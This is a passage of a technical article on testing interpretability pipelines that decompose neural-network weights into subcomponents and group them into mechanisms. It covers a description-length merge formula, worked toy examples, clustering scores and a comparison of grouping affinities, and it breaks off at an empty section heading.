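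The grouping step scores each grouping in bits, following the minimum description length principle, which prefers the shortest description of the data. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine two kinds of reader. A reader who wants to know what the network used across the whole dataset already has a list of all k groups, so naming one takes log₂k bits. A reader who sees only a single input has no list and needs the group's matrices, which take more bits for groups of higher rank. The setting α determines how much the second reader counts.

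*Clustering Words with the MDL Principle* explains that the standard form of the principle also counts the length of the model, which here is the list of groups. Bushnaq and colleagues leave it out because the reader needs the list only once, so its length is negligible for a large dataset. The omission hardly matters in a small test either. The matrices take the same space however we group them, and recording which of seven groups each of seven subcomponents belongs to takes about 20 bits, while the description lengths in the example below are thousands of bits.

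The algorithm counts a merged group as needed whenever any of its members is needed, which can overstate how often the group is needed. For example, suppose the cancelling parts J and −J from the previous section both have an importance of 1 on every input. Merging them gives a matrix of zeros, which has no effect on the network, but the algorithm still counts the group as needed on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is conservative in this way.

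### What a merge changes

Let S be the sum of all the s_i. The published formula for the change in cost when groups i and j merge is

ΔL = (S − s_i − s_j) log₂((k−1)/k) + s_ij log₂(k−1) − (s_i + s_j) log₂k + α[s_ij(r_i + r_j) − s_i r_i − s_j r_j]

Bushnaq and colleagues define s_ij as the co-activation count, the number of inputs on which the network needs both groups. With that definition, the formula doesn't give the change in cost.

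Before the merge, the two groups cost s_i(log₂k + αr_i) and s_j(log₂k + αr_j). After it, a single group of rank r_i + r_j takes their place in a list of k − 1. Its cost is log₂(k−1) + α(r_i + r_j) for every input that needs it, so s_ij has to be the number of those inputs. The network needs the merged group whenever it needs either member. If c is the co-activation count, then

s_ij = s_i + s_j − c

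Substituting this into the formula and collecting terms gives a simpler version:

ΔL = −S log₂(k/(k−1)) − c log₂(k−1) + α[(s_i − c)r_j + (s_j − c)r_i]

The first term is the bits saved on every group in the list, because naming one of k − 1 groups takes slightly fewer bits than naming one of k. The second is the bits saved on inputs that need both groups, since one name now covers them. The third is the bits added by merging, because an input that needs only one of the two groups now has to include the other's matrices as well.

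The paper's advice on choosing α supports this reading. Suppose the network needs each of two rank-one subcomponents on s inputs, and a fraction q of those inputs need both, so c = qs. If k is large, we can treat log₂(k−1) as log₂k and, following the paper, ignore the first term. Merging then lowers the cost when

α < q/(1−q) · log₂(k)/2

Bushnaq and colleagues give this same inequality. If s_ij were the co-activation count, merging would lower the cost for any q and any positive α, and the algorithm would keep merging until everything was in one group. The slip is probably only in the notation, but anyone who implements the algorithm from the paper could copy it into their code. A test on correct inputs would catch it immediately.

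### A worked example with seven subcomponents

The small identity model has five columns of W and two halves of the identity matrix. If 1,000 inputs have exactly one feature each, with 200 inputs per feature, the network needs each column on 200 inputs and both identity halves on all 1,000, so S = 3,000. We calculated the figures below from the corrected formula; Bushnaq and colleagues do not report them.

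| First merge | Correct? | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| The two halves of the identity | Yes | −3,252 |
| One column and one half of the identity | No | −1,184 + 800α |
| Two columns | No | −667 + 400α |

Merging the identity halves reduces the description length at any α, because the network never needs one without the other. Merging two columns also reduces it when α is below about 1.67, although it never should, since no input needs both. The paper's inequality gives a threshold of 0 because it omits the saving from a shorter list, which is 667 bits here.

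The error matters because people would naturally also use the inequality to choose α. To make two subcomponents merge if at least half of their inputs need both, they would set q to 0.5, which gives α = log₂(7)/2, or about 1.4. The next table shows the results at that setting if the algorithm always makes the merge that gives the lowest objective value.

| Merge | Groups left | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
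| The two halves of the identity | 6 | −3,252 |
| Columns 1 and 2 | 5 | +34 |
| Columns 3 and 4 | 4 | −84 |
| Column 5 and the identity | 3 | −27 |
| Columns 1 and 2 with the group containing the identity | 2 | +227 |
| The last two groups | 1 | +280 |

The correct answer is the six groups after the first merge. Bushnaq and colleagues return the groups from the iteration at which the change in cost crosses zero, but here it crosses zero three times. Stopping at the first crossing gives the correct answer. Choosing the lowest total cost saves 77 bits but gives three groups, two that join unrelated columns and one that joins a column to the identity. Someone implementing the algorithm must choose between these rules, and the paper's list of contributions describes the original version as stopping at the minimum.

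On a model this small, the tester can check the cost function without running the algorithm. There are only 877 ways to group seven subcomponents, so a program can calculate the cost of each grouping. The correct grouping has the lowest cost only if α is above about 1.46. Below that, even a perfect search would return the wrong grouping, so the fault is in the cost function or the choice of α.

The search itself adds errors. Bushnaq and colleagues rank the merges from best to worst and choose each with a probability proportional to e^(−γJ), where J is 0 for the best, 1 for the next, and so on. The randomness helps the algorithm avoid getting stuck with a grouping that no single merge can improve. They set γ to 0.2, so the algorithm mostly chooses among roughly the five best merges.

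In a network with hundreds of correct merges to make, the merge ranked second or fifth is usually correct too. The small identity model has only one correct merge among 21, and at γ = 0.2 the algorithm picks it first only 18% of the time. Since the algorithm never splits a group, the other 82% of runs can't reach the correct answer at any α. Results are worse on the large identity model, where the algorithm has to join ten parts and fewer correct merges remain after each join. A run has only about a 5% chance of assembling the whole block without making a wrong merge.

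A tester should therefore begin with a version that always takes the lowest-cost merge, which is equivalent to a very large γ. If this version succeeds and the random version fails, the problem is in the search. Running the random version many times and keeping the lowest-cost result would help. On the small model, 20 runs have a 98% chance of including at least one that starts correctly.

### Why a longer list does not remove the problem

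The short list only partly explains the wrong merges, so they would not all disappear in a real network. For large k, the saving from a shorter list is about 1.44 S/k, which is 1.44 times the average number of inputs that need a group. Adding groups doesn't reduce this saving if the new groups are needed as often as the old ones. A thousand copies of the small identity model, all running on the same inputs, would have 7,000 subcomponents, but the threshold for wrongly merging two columns would fall only from 1.67 to 1.55.

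A longer list of subcomponents helps because it allows a higher α. The rule for merging subcomponents that occur together half the time gives α = 1.4 with seven subcomponents, which is below the threshold for wrong merges, and α = 6.4 with 7,000, which is far above it. A grouping algorithm can therefore look worse on a small toy model than it would on a larger network, particularly if the tester chooses α with the large-k inequality.

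Rare subcomponents remain a problem at any size. The saving depends on how often the network uses an average group, while the price of merging two groups depends on how often it uses those two. If two rank-one subcomponents never occur together, merging them lowers the cost whenever

α < 1.44 × (average use of a group) / (s_i + s_j)

For two subcomponents of average use, the threshold is 0.72. For two that are ten times rarer, it is 7.2.

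The decomposed language model needs an average of 205 of its 9,972 subcomponents at each position. If we choose α so that pairs that occur together half the time are merged, α is about 6.6. At the first merge, the cost function then favours joining any two subcomponents that the model needs on less than about 0.22% of positions each, even if it never needs them together. Bushnaq and colleagues say they did not tune α carefully, and they don't report groups like this, but anyone who uses the algorithm on a large model should look for groups of rare, unrelated subcomponents.

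Giving common groups shorter names, as Morse code does with common letters, might fix this. If naming group i takes log₂(S/s_i) bits, merging two equally common groups that never occur together saves one bit each time the network uses either. The threshold for two rank-one subcomponents is then α = 1, no matter how rare they are. This is only a calculation, and the new cost function would need the same tests as the old one.

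### Scoring groups with the adjusted Rand index

A tester could compare the returned groups with the true ones using the Rand index, which is the share of pairs of subcomponents that the algorithm correctly joined or correctly kept apart. The index is misleading when most pairs belong apart. The seven subcomponents here form 21 pairs, only one of which belongs together, so an algorithm that leaves all seven separate still gets 20 pairs right.

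The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for agreement by chance. Let N be the number of pairs, A the number joined in the true grouping, B the number joined in the returned grouping, and T the number joined in both. If we kept the group sizes but shuffled the subcomponents at random, the expected value of T would be AB/N. The index is

ARI = (T − AB/N) / ((A + B)/2 − AB/N)

It is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random groupings. It can also be slightly negative.

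| Returned groups | Pairs right | ARI |
|---|---|---|
| Identity halves joined, all columns separate (correct) | 21 of 21 | 1 |
| All seven separate | 20 of 21 | 0 |
| Identity halves joined, two columns also joined to each other | 20 of 21 | 0.64 |
| Identity halves and one column joined together | 19 of 21 | 0.46 |
| All seven together | 1 of 21 | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same number of correct pairs, although one algorithm found the only real group and the other found nothing. Their ARI scores differ clearly.

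The index has two weaknesses on the plain superposition model, where nothing should merge and so A is 0. Every wrong answer has an ARI of 0, whether the algorithm joined two subcomponents or all of them, and the right answer gives 0/0, which software usually reports as 1. For such models, counting the wrong merges is more informative.

The other weakness is that large groups dominate the score. On the two-layer residual network, an algorithm that assembles the block of 50 but misses every cross-layer pair has an ARI of 0.96, even though it recovers only one of the 101 mechanisms. A tester should therefore also report how many mechanisms the algorithm recovered exactly.

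### A larger test with predicted thresholds

The large identity model described earlier is a harder test, because features 1 and 2 always occur together and features 3 and 4 sometimes do. The threshold of about 2.8 bits for merging columns 3 and 4 came from Braun and colleagues' rule, and VPD's cost function gives a different threshold.

After all the merges that should happen at any α, 40 groups remain. The corrected formula then gives these thresholds:

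| Possible merge | Lowers the cost if α is below |
|---|---|
| Columns 3 and 4 | 4.7 |
| Two unrelated columns | 1.2 |
| An unrelated column and the identity block | 0.45 |

At α = 3, the algorithm should merge columns 3 and 4 and keep the other columns apart. At α = 6, it should keep all the columns apart. A tester who used the earlier threshold of 2.8 would record the merge at α = 3 as an error, even though the algorithm had correctly minimised its objective.

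The lower end needs some margin. A single merge of unrelated columns stops lowering the total cost at about 1.2, but merging many pairs at once still lowers it up to about 1.5. Similarly, in the smaller model, two merges lowered the cost where one did not. Braun and colleagues had already pointed out that everything merges under their cost function when α is 0, and the same is true of VPD's.

### Adding noise to the activity

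An algorithm that works on perfect tables may still fail on the imperfect ones a real decomposition produces. The tester can corrupt the true table by known amounts and record the amount at which the groups start to contain errors.

If the table misses some activity, the grouping step can leave parts separate that belong together. Suppose the table for the small identity model misses each identity half on a random 5% of inputs, independently. The two halves then no longer match exactly, and merging them is worthwhile only if α is below about 31, whereas with a perfect table there was no upper limit. Raising α to prevent wrong merges is therefore safe only if the recorded activity is accurate.

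False activity does the most damage when it falls on the same inputs for several subcomponents. In the large model at α = 3, marking two unrelated columns as needed on the same extra 3% of inputs is enough to merge them. If the false marks fall on each column independently, merging them takes nearly half of all inputs. The tester should try both kinds of noise, because testing only with independent noise would make the algorithm look very robust. Shared noise seems more realistic, since an input with many features present could slightly raise many importances at once.

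The threshold that turns importances into zeros and ones determines how much of this noise reaches the grouping step. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner grouped subcomponents from 20 published decompositions of toy networks by co-activation, each time using the true number of groups. The average ARI was 0.76 with a threshold of 0.01 (VPD's default), 0.98 with a threshold of 0.1, and 0.99 with no threshold.

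Those decompositions were learned, so they weren't perfectly correct, and supplying the true number of groups removes the need for a stopping rule. The comparison therefore doesn't test VPD's full algorithm, but it isolates the threshold fairly well because everything else stayed the same. The loss also varied a lot around its average. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between a threshold of 0.01 and unrounded importances runs from −0.68 to 0, which suggests that the low threshold badly damaged the groups in some kinds of network and did little harm in others.

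### Making mechanisms rare

To test the weakness with rare subcomponents, the tester can make features 39 and 40 of the large model ten times rarer, so that each is present on 0.5% of inputs, while keeping them unrelated. The algorithm then merges their columns for any α below about 10, but merges columns 3 and 4 only below about 4.6. No value of α, the algorithm's main setting, merges columns 3 and 4 while keeping the two rare ones apart, so adjusting α cannot produce a written answer that requires both.

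The sample of inputs can also be too small. If a mechanism never occurs in it, its subcomponents have s_i = 0, the same as subcomponents that the network never uses. Merging any two subcomponents with s_i = 0 adds no penalty and shortens the list, so the algorithm puts them all in one group. The tester should remove unused subcomponents before grouping and check that every mechanism in the written answer occurs often enough in the sample to be counted. A mechanism that occurs on average once per 10,000 inputs has about a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 10,000.

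### When mechanisms share a subcomponent

The algorithm puts each subcomponent in exactly one group, but a network might use one subcomponent in two mechanisms. Suppose mechanism A uses subcomponents 1 and 2, mechanism B uses 2 and 3, and each mechanism is active on a different 5% of inputs. Subcomponent 2 is then active on 10% of inputs. The correct groups would be {1, 2} and {2, 3}, but the algorithm can't return both because they share subcomponent 2.

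With 40 groups and the same total activity as in the large identity model, merging 1 with 2 improves the objective when α is below about 7.3, and so does adding 3 to the result. The algorithm therefore joins all three below that threshold and keeps all three apart above it. The ARI can't score this case properly either, because it allows only one correct group for each subcomponent. The tester has to decide in advance which answers to accept, or report separately whether the algorithm found each mechanism.

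Such overlap is a realistic possibility, and the output matrix of the repaired compressed computation model may be an example.

### Mechanisms that always occur together

Some failures are unavoidable for any method that uses only information about which subcomponents are active. If the network needs two subcomponents on exactly the same inputs, their columns in the table are identical. They could be two parts of one mechanism, like the halves of the identity matrix, or two unrelated mechanisms whose features always occur together in the data. The table is the same in both cases, so the algorithm gives the same answer.

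Under the description-length principle, merging two mechanisms that always activate together is correct. Braun and colleagues treat a rank-two part as two rank-one parts that always co-activate, so they draw no further distinction. Someone who wants to edit one mechanism without changing the other will disagree. If two control bits in the hand-coded network of gated functions were always on together in the data, the network's designer would still know that the two functions use separate neurons. A tester should write down beforehand whether such a pair counts as one mechanism or two.

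The tester can help the algorithm separate the two features by adding inputs on which only one of them is present, but a few won't be enough. In the large model at α = 3, two features that are each present on 5% of inputs stay merged until each one appears without the other on about 65% of the inputs that contain it. A person could infer from a single such input that the mechanisms can operate separately, but the cost function gives that input no more weight than any other.

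Methods based on correlation have a different problem with a mechanism that the network uses on every input, because correlation is undefined if an importance never changes. *Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* groups subcomponents by the Pearson correlation of their importances and reports recovering the known circuits of synthetic models. In the seven-subcomponent example, both identity halves have an importance of 1 on every input, so this method would need a special rule to join them. A table for testing such a method should include some inputs on which no feature is present.

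### Mechanisms whose parts are not active together

Grouping by co-activation can also fail to join parts that belong together. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that their algorithm counts only co-activation at the same position in a text. In an attention head, a query at one position is compared with keys at other positions. The query and key matrices can therefore have subcomponents that implement a single mechanism but are never active at the same position.

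The two-layer transformer that Christensen and Smith trained is a ready-made test. In its first layer, the query subcomponent matters at the target token and the key subcomponent matters one position earlier, at the special token, so a correct activity table has no position where both are 1. Even with this correct table, the algorithm will keep the two apart at any α high enough to keep unrelated subcomponents apart.

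Counting co-activation anywhere in the same sequence would join them, but it could also join every other mechanism the model uses once per sequence. Counting how often one subcomponent is active exactly one position after the other would be more precise. That works for this head, which always looks one token back, but it would not work for the second layer, where the distance between the final token and the target token varies between sequences.

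Mayner also built 27 artificial decompositions with known groups in which co-activation carried no useful information. Grouping by co-activation did no better than chance on these, with an average ARI of −0.001, although the same kind of grouping was nearly perfect on the published toy networks. A high score on one set of toy models therefore shows that co-activation reflects the mechanisms in those models, but testers need separate evidence that it does so elsewhere.

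## Comparing grouping methods with the decomposition held fixed

Co-activation is one affinity, or score of how strongly two subcomponents belong together. To test whether another affinity groups them better, a tester can compute several affinities on the same finished decomposition. Each affinity then works on the same subcomponents with the same flaws, so any difference between the resulting groups comes from the affinity. If the tester trained a new decomposition for each affinity, the difference could instead come from a lucky random initialization.

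Mayner ran this comparison on the 20 published decompositions mentioned earlier: five SPD decompositions for each of the one-, two- and three-layer residual networks, and five VPD decompositions of a two-layer network. Mayner had predicted that an affinity based on Fisher information, explained below, would recover the mechanisms better than co-activation. Instead, co-activation recovered them almost perfectly and the Fisher affinity did no better than chance.

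The experiment was published as a web report on Goodfire's sharing site, with no sign of peer review or outside replication. Goodfire also sells Silico, which its *Build AI models the way you write software* describes as an agent that plans and runs experiments. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, mentions that users can share their projects. Silico may therefore have done part of the work, but this is a guess, and the byline names only Mayner. The report also expands VPD as "variational" instead of "adversarial" parameter decomposition, an error that a reviewer who knew the method would probably have caught.

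### What the affinities measure

Co-activation uses only the causal importances. The binary version rounds them to 0 or 1, and the continuous version leaves them unrounded. Once the importance predictor exists, computing either version takes only forward passes through the network.

Fisher information measures how strongly a network's output responds to small changes in its parameters. To get an affinity from it, give each subcomponent a multiplier, and let Jᵢ(x) be the change in the output per unit change in the multiplier of subcomponent i. For a network trained on squared error, the usual form is

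F(i, j) = E[Jᵢ · Jⱼ] / √(E[Jᵢ · Jᵢ] E[Jⱼ · Jⱼ])

where E is the average over inputs. The result is 1 if the two subcomponents always push the output the same way, and 0 if they push it in perpendicular directions or never affect it on the same input. The weights enter only through their effect on the output. Computing the affinity takes gradients for every subcomponent, which costs more than counting activity.

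K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, approximates Fisher information with two smaller matrices. Let A be the average of aaᵀ over the activations a that enter a weight matrix, and let G be the average of ggᵀ over the gradients g at that matrix's output. The affinity between two subcomponents uvᵀ and pqᵀ of the matrix, before any scaling, is

(vᵀAq)(uᵀGp)

It is high when the two subcomponents read from directions that tend to vary together and write to directions that affect the loss in similar ways. For subcomponents in different layers, the averages are taken over products of activations, or of gradients, from the two layers. The full Fisher information matrix for a 1,000-by-50 weight matrix would have 2.5 billion entries, while A and G together have about a million.

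Unlike the other two, K-FAC uses the vectors u and v directly. An affinity based on these vectors alone would be risky. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread reports that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, many connections link features that never occurred together in millions of tokens, so the weights alone would suggest interactions that the data don't show. K-FAC has some protection against this because A and G come from data.

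The small identity model from the previous section shows how Fisher information can go wrong. Its two identity halves, aaᵀ and bbᵀ, push the hidden vector in perpendicular directions, so their Fisher affinity is 0 even though they belong together. A column of W and an identity half push the hidden vector in partly the same direction. The affinities below are for one feature present at a time, with effects measured at the hidden layer.

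| Pair | Same mechanism? | Co-activation | Fisher affinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two identity halves | Yes | 1,000 inputs | 0 |
| A column and an identity half | No | 200 inputs | 0.32 on average |
| Two columns | No | 0 inputs | 0 |

Any procedure that merges the components with the highest Fisher affinity first will join a column to the identity matrix. The same could happen in the output matrices of the residual networks, because higher-rank mechanisms normally have perpendicular effects.

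### Giving learned subcomponents true labels

To score an affinity on learned subcomponents, the tester has to know which mechanism each one belongs to. In the previous section, the subcomponents and their groups both came from the written answer. A learned decomposition returns subcomponents in no particular order, and some are imperfect, so the tester has to match them to the mechanisms.

For the input matrices of the residual networks, the neuron contributions that Bushnaq and colleagues use to check SPD can supply the labels. Take a subcomponent u vᵀ and a feature i with embedding eᵢ. The subcomponent's contribution to the feature is the vector

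(rᵢW_out) ⊙ (u vᵀeᵢ)

where rᵢ is the direction that reads output i from the residual stream, W_out is the output matrix, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors neuron by neuron. The tester computes the length of this vector for every feature and labels the subcomponent with the feature that gives the greatest length. If feature 7 gives 0.40 and no other feature gives more than 0.03, the label is 7. Mayner treats subcomponents of different layers' input matrices as one mechanism if they have the same feature label.

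The output matrices need a separate rule because the expected answer for them is one block whose subcomponents don't correspond to single features. Labelling all these subcomponents as members of the block relies on the disputed argument about what the network must be doing, so the output matrices are worth scoring separately.

The tester should label subcomponents using the weights rather than the causal importances. If the tester labelled each subcomponent by the feature that activates it, co-activation would score well by construction. Labels from the weights still give co-activation an advantage on SPD's decompositions. If v picks up only feature 7, SPD's importance predictor receives a number close to zero whenever feature 7 is absent, so the predicted importance should also be close to zero. A nearly perfect score for co-activation therefore reflects how cleanly SPD separated the features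 as much as how well co-activation works as a grouping method.

Most subcomponents that match no mechanism are unused and have negligible weights. The tester should remove these before scoring and report how many there were. In the two-layer network, SPD had 1,600 subcomponents available and should need 250. If the other 1,350 shared the label "none", they would form over 900,000 same-label pairs, compared with 1,325 real ones, and the score would mostly measure how well the affinity groups unused subcomponents. The tester should list any large subcomponent that matches no mechanism as a decomposition error.

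Some subcomponents match several mechanisms. For example, one might contribute 0.30 to feature 7 and 0.25 to feature 12. If it is labelled only with feature 7, an affinity measure that also links it to feature 12's subcomponents is penalised for a correct link. The tester can leave out subcomponents whose best match doesn't exceed the second best by a set margin, such as a factor of two. Alternatively, the tester can give the subcomponent both labels and count two subcomponents as belonging together if they share any label. This works for scores based on pairs, but the adjusted Rand index requires one label per subcomponent. Reporting the score with and without the ambiguous subcomponents shows whether leaving them out changes the result.

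Mayner excluded all ten output matrices in the five VPD decompositions because their subcomponents failed a check on how well they aligned with the outputs they write to. The VPD results therefore cover only the pairing of subcomponents across the two input matrices. Mayner excluded nothing from the SPD results.

### Scoring pairs before any merging

The grouping step computes affinities between subcomponents and then merges subcomponents according to them, and a tester can examine these two parts separately. The area under the curve (AUC) tests the affinities alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen pair of subcomponents from the same mechanism has a higher affinity than a randomly chosen pair from different mechanisms, with a tie counting as half. A perfect affinity scores 1, and a random one scores 0.5 on average. A score below 0.5 means that the affinity tends to rank different-mechanism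 pairs above same-mechanism pairs.

The name comes from a plot that compares true and false positives at every cutoff, but the tester can also compute the AUC by counting. Jaskowiak, Costa and Campello (2020), in *The Area Under the ROC Curve as a Measure of Clustering Quality*, give an example with seven objects in groups of four and three. Nine pairs belong together and 12 don't, and comparing each of the nine with each of the 12 takes 108 comparisons. One object in the larger group lies close to the smaller group, which makes nine comparisons come out wrong, so the AUC is 99/108, or 0.917. They use the AUC to judge a grouping when nobody knows the right one, but they note that earlier researchers had used it to compare similarity measures against known labels, as Mayner does.

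Jaskowiak and colleagues prove that random groupings have an average AUC of 0.5 whatever the number and sizes of the groups, so AUCs can be compared across toy models with very different structures. In the identity example above, co-activation has an AUC of 1 and the Fisher affinity has an AUC of 0.25. The Fisher affinity scores the pair of identity halves the same as the ten pairs of columns and lower than the ten pairs that mix a column with an identity half.

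A high AUC doesn't guarantee good groups. The two-layer network has 1,325 pairs that should merge (correct pairs) and 29,800 that should stay apart (incorrect pairs). Suppose every correct pair outranks 94% of the incorrect pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.94. The other 6%, about 1,790 incorrect pairs, could still outrank every correct pair. A program that merges pairs from the top of the ranking down would then make only incorrect merges at first.

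*Clustering Validation with The Area Under Precision-Recall Curves* (Jaskowiak and Costa, 2023) scores the same pairs with precision and recall instead. Precision is the share of pairs above a cutoff that are correct, meaning they belong together, and recall is the share of all correct pairs that fall above it. In this example, the cutoff that captures every correct pair has a precision of only 43%, which reveals the problem.

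Like the adjusted Rand index, the AUC can be high despite a failure on small mechanisms. In the two-layer network, an affinity that ranked the output block's pairs perfectly and the cross-layer pairs at random would still have an AUC of 0.96, so the tester should compute the AUC separately for each kind of pair.

### Results for ten affinities

Mayner measured the AUC of each affinity, then merged the subcomponents into the true number of groups and computed the adjusted Rand index (ARI). The table gives averages over the 20 decompositions.

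| Affinity | AUC | ARI |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous co-activation | 0.997 | 0.992 |
| Co-activation, threshold 0.1 | 0.997 | 0.976 |
| Co-activation, threshold 0.01 | 0.982 | 0.761 |
| K-FAC | 0.942 | 0.248 |
| Tangent-field | 0.870 | 0.211 |
| Conditional Fisher | 0.658 | 0.096 |
| Shuffled control | 0.501 | −0.001 |
| Fisher | 0.422 | −0.012 |
| Hellinger | 0.711 | −0.014 |
| Identity-G control | 0.449 | −0.021 |

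Tangent-field is another gradient-based affinity, and conditional Fisher is a variant of the Fisher affinity. Hellinger is named after a standard distance between probability distributions. Identity-G is a control that removes information about direction.

This outcome refutes the hypothesis under the rules Mayner set beforehand. The difference between Fisher and continuous co-activation is 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.02), and Fisher did worse on every decomposition. Fisher's AUC is below 0.5, so it fails before any merging. Hellinger and K-FAC fail during merging, which discards most of the information their affinities contain about the mechanisms.

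The perpendicular effects in the identity example may explain part of Fisher's failure but can't explain all of it. Fisher also scored about zero on the VPD decompositions, where only the input matrices counted. Two subcomponents for the same feature should push the same output in the same direction there, which is the easy case for the formula above.

K-FAC's ARI was 0.80 on the VPD decompositions, so its overall average implies a mean of only about 0.06 on the SPD ones. VPD's subcomponents might suit K-FAC better, or K-FAC might fail mainly on the output matrices, which only the SPD results include. Rescoring the two- and three-layer SPD decompositions without their output matrices would show which explanation is right.

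Supplying the true number of groups also inflates the scores. When Mayner repeated the comparison over a range of group counts, continuous co-activation's average lead over the shuffled control fell to 0.47. Shuffled affinities score about zero at any count, so co-activation itself must have averaged roughly 0.47. It still scored higher than Fisher in 99.6% of these comparisons, so the ranking seems reliable even though the near-perfect score depends on knowing the number of groups.

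### When the baseline must work first

A new affinity can look good simply because the baseline is broken. Mayner therefore decided in advance to count a comparison only if the co-activation baseline reached an AUC of at least 0.60. The baseline easily met this threshold on the published decompositions.

It failed on the 27 artificial decompositions described at the end of the previous section, where binary co-activation had an AUC of 0.47. Fisher reached an ARI of 0.36 on these and K-FAC 0.31, while co-activation scored zero. Without the rule, these scores would look like a clear win for Fisher. Mayner concludes only that Fisher recovers some structure in this setting, which seems right. The result shows that Fisher beats chance there, but not that it beats a working alternative or will help wherever co-activation fails.

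Mayner also constructed cases with known mechanisms in which the inputs that trigger two mechanisms could vary separately from their effects on the output. When the triggers were independent but the effects were the same, co-activation beat Fisher by 0.48, as Mayner had expected. Across all the cases, Fisher was ahead by 0.16, but the interval, −0.03 to 0.34, includes zero, so the result doesn't establish which method is better overall.

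A threshold of 0.60 is rather low, since Hellinger would pass it with an AUC of 0.71 even though its groups were no better than random. A stricter rule could also require the baseline to produce good groups on at least one model. The threshold also has to depend on the number of pairs. The small identity model has only one pair that belongs together, so a random affinity would reach 0.60 there 43% of the time.

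If the baseline fails, the tester should run it on a model where it has worked before. If it fails there too, that suggests a bug in the code or the labels. If it works there, the new model probably has mechanisms that the baseline can't detect, which is a useful result.

### Controls for luck and for bugs

Shuffling the labels among the subcomponents keeps the group sizes but breaks their link to the mechanisms. If an affinity still scores well above 0.5, the test is faulty, perhaps because the program breaks ties by the order of the subcomponents. Repeating the shuffle a thousand times also shows how much the AUC varies around 0.5 by chance on that model.

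Scoring random subcomponents tests whether the score depends on training. The VPD appendix includes this control for its comparison between random starting points. The average similarity between a subcomponent and its closest match in another run was 0.28 after training and 0.012 before, so the learned subcomponents agree far more than chance would produce. Bushnaq and colleagues give no such baseline for grouped components, whose similarity was 0.32, so we can't tell whether grouping added any agreement. Grouping the subcomponents at random, with the same group sizes, would provide that baseline.

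The control also has to involve as wide a search as the real method. *verified knowledge extraction from language models relations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes two attempts to read facts from a small language model's internals that looked like clear successes. In both cases, the apparent success disappeared once the random baseline was given as wide a search as the real method. A tester who tries ten affinities and reports the best should compare it with the best of ten shuffled ones. Picking the best of ten hardly matters for a lead as large as co-activation's, but it could easily account for a lead of 0.02.

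The comparison also needs several random starting points, but five decompositions of one network don't count as five different networks. Mayner's confidence intervals allow for this by resampling the four families of decompositions first, then the individual decompositions. With only four families, one bad family can dominate the result.

This probably explains the wide interval for the 0.01 threshold in the previous section. That interval is close to what the resampling would give if nearly all the loss came from a single family. In that case, the family's ARI would have fallen by about 0.9, from almost perfect to almost random. Its AUC must still have been at least 0.93, since the average over all four families was 0.982. The family is probably the VPD one or the three-layer SPD one, because both kinds of decomposition are known to have many importances slightly above zero.

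### Comparing affinities without known labels

Mayner also compared affinities on VPD's decomposition of the 67-million-parameter language model, whose true mechanisms are unknown. Mayner measured how much the model's predictions changed when the program kept only some of the groups. Mayner fixed the rules before calculating any test results, and chose 1,024 groups using separate text. Continuous co-activation did best again, and K-FAC, tangent-field, Fisher and identity-G were all clearly worse.

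This measure favours co-activation, because VPD trains its causal importances to predict which subcomponents can be removed without changing the output. Identity-G had the lowest ARI on the toy networks, but on the language model it came closest to co-activation, ahead of K-FAC and tangent-field.

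## Running the joined pipeline and locating the failure

After testing the decomposition and the grouping separately, a tester still has to run them together and explain the result. The best tool for this is oracle substitution, which means replacing one stage's output with the correct answer and running the rest of the pipeline as usual. With two stages, there are four possible runs:

| | Correct grouping | The pipeline's own grouping |
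|---|---|---|
| True subcomponents | Scorer run: does a perfect answer get a perfect score? | Grouping run: how many errors does the grouping step make on perfect input? |
| Learned subcomponents | Decomposition run: how well could the pipeline do if its grouping were perfect? | Joined run: how well does the whole pipeline do? |

The written answer gives the importances of the true subcomponents. To group learned subcomponents correctly, the tester labels each with its mechanism, as in the previous section, and sums those that share a label.

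All four runs need the same score, and it has to compare finished components with mechanisms. The adjusted Rand index doesn't work because the groups in the decomposition run are the labels, so the index is always 1 there. For example, a mechanism could count as recovered if some component differs from it by at most 20% of the mechanism's size, measured over all the weight matrices together. Each component would count for only one mechanism. If a pipeline leaves the two halves of the small identity matrix separate, each half differs from the whole by 71%, so the identity would count as missed.

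### The same score from opposite faults

The two pipelines below are invented. Each score is the share of mechanisms recovered on a toy model with 100 mechanisms.

| Run | Pipeline A | Pipeline B |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grouping | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Decomposition | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Joined | 0.68 | 0.68 |

In pipeline A, perfect grouping would raise the joined score by 2 points, while a perfect decomposition would raise it by 27. In pipeline B, perfect grouping would raise the score more than a perfect decomposition would.

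*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) used this kind of substitution on a program that captions images. One stage lists the words that fit the image, another writes possible captions, and a third picks the best one. Paid workers corrected each stage's output for 1,000 images. Without corrections, 57.8% of the captions were satisfactory. Correcting the word list raised this to 68.0%, correcting the possible captions to 59.3%, and correcting the final choice to 73.6%. The system's designers had expected the word list to matter more than the final choice.

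The tester should also compare the runs mechanism by mechanism. For each mechanism that the joined run misses, the two runs with a single substitution suggest where the fault is:

| Grouping run | Decomposition run | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered | Missed | Decomposition |
| Missed | Recovered | Grouping |
| Missed | Missed | Both |
| Recovered | Recovered | The join between them |

*Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2022), a practical guide to building such systems, gives a simpler procedure. The tester corrects the output of the earliest stage and, if the final answer is now right, attributes the error to that stage. Otherwise, the tester moves on to the next one. This gives every error a single cause, but it would attribute every failure at the join to the decomposition, because supplying the true subcomponents fixes those failures too. The actual cause might be a badly chosen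 threshold between the stages.

Substitution can also check a diagnosis made some other way. *MoDitector* (2025) searches a simulator for dangerous situations caused by particular modules of a self-driving system. After blaming a module, the researchers reran the situation with correct outputs from that module, starting at its first error. This prevented all of the failures blamed on planning or control, but only about 89% of those blamed on perception or on predicting other vehicles' movements, leaving roughly one in ten of those diagnoses unconfirmed.

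### When the joined score is too high

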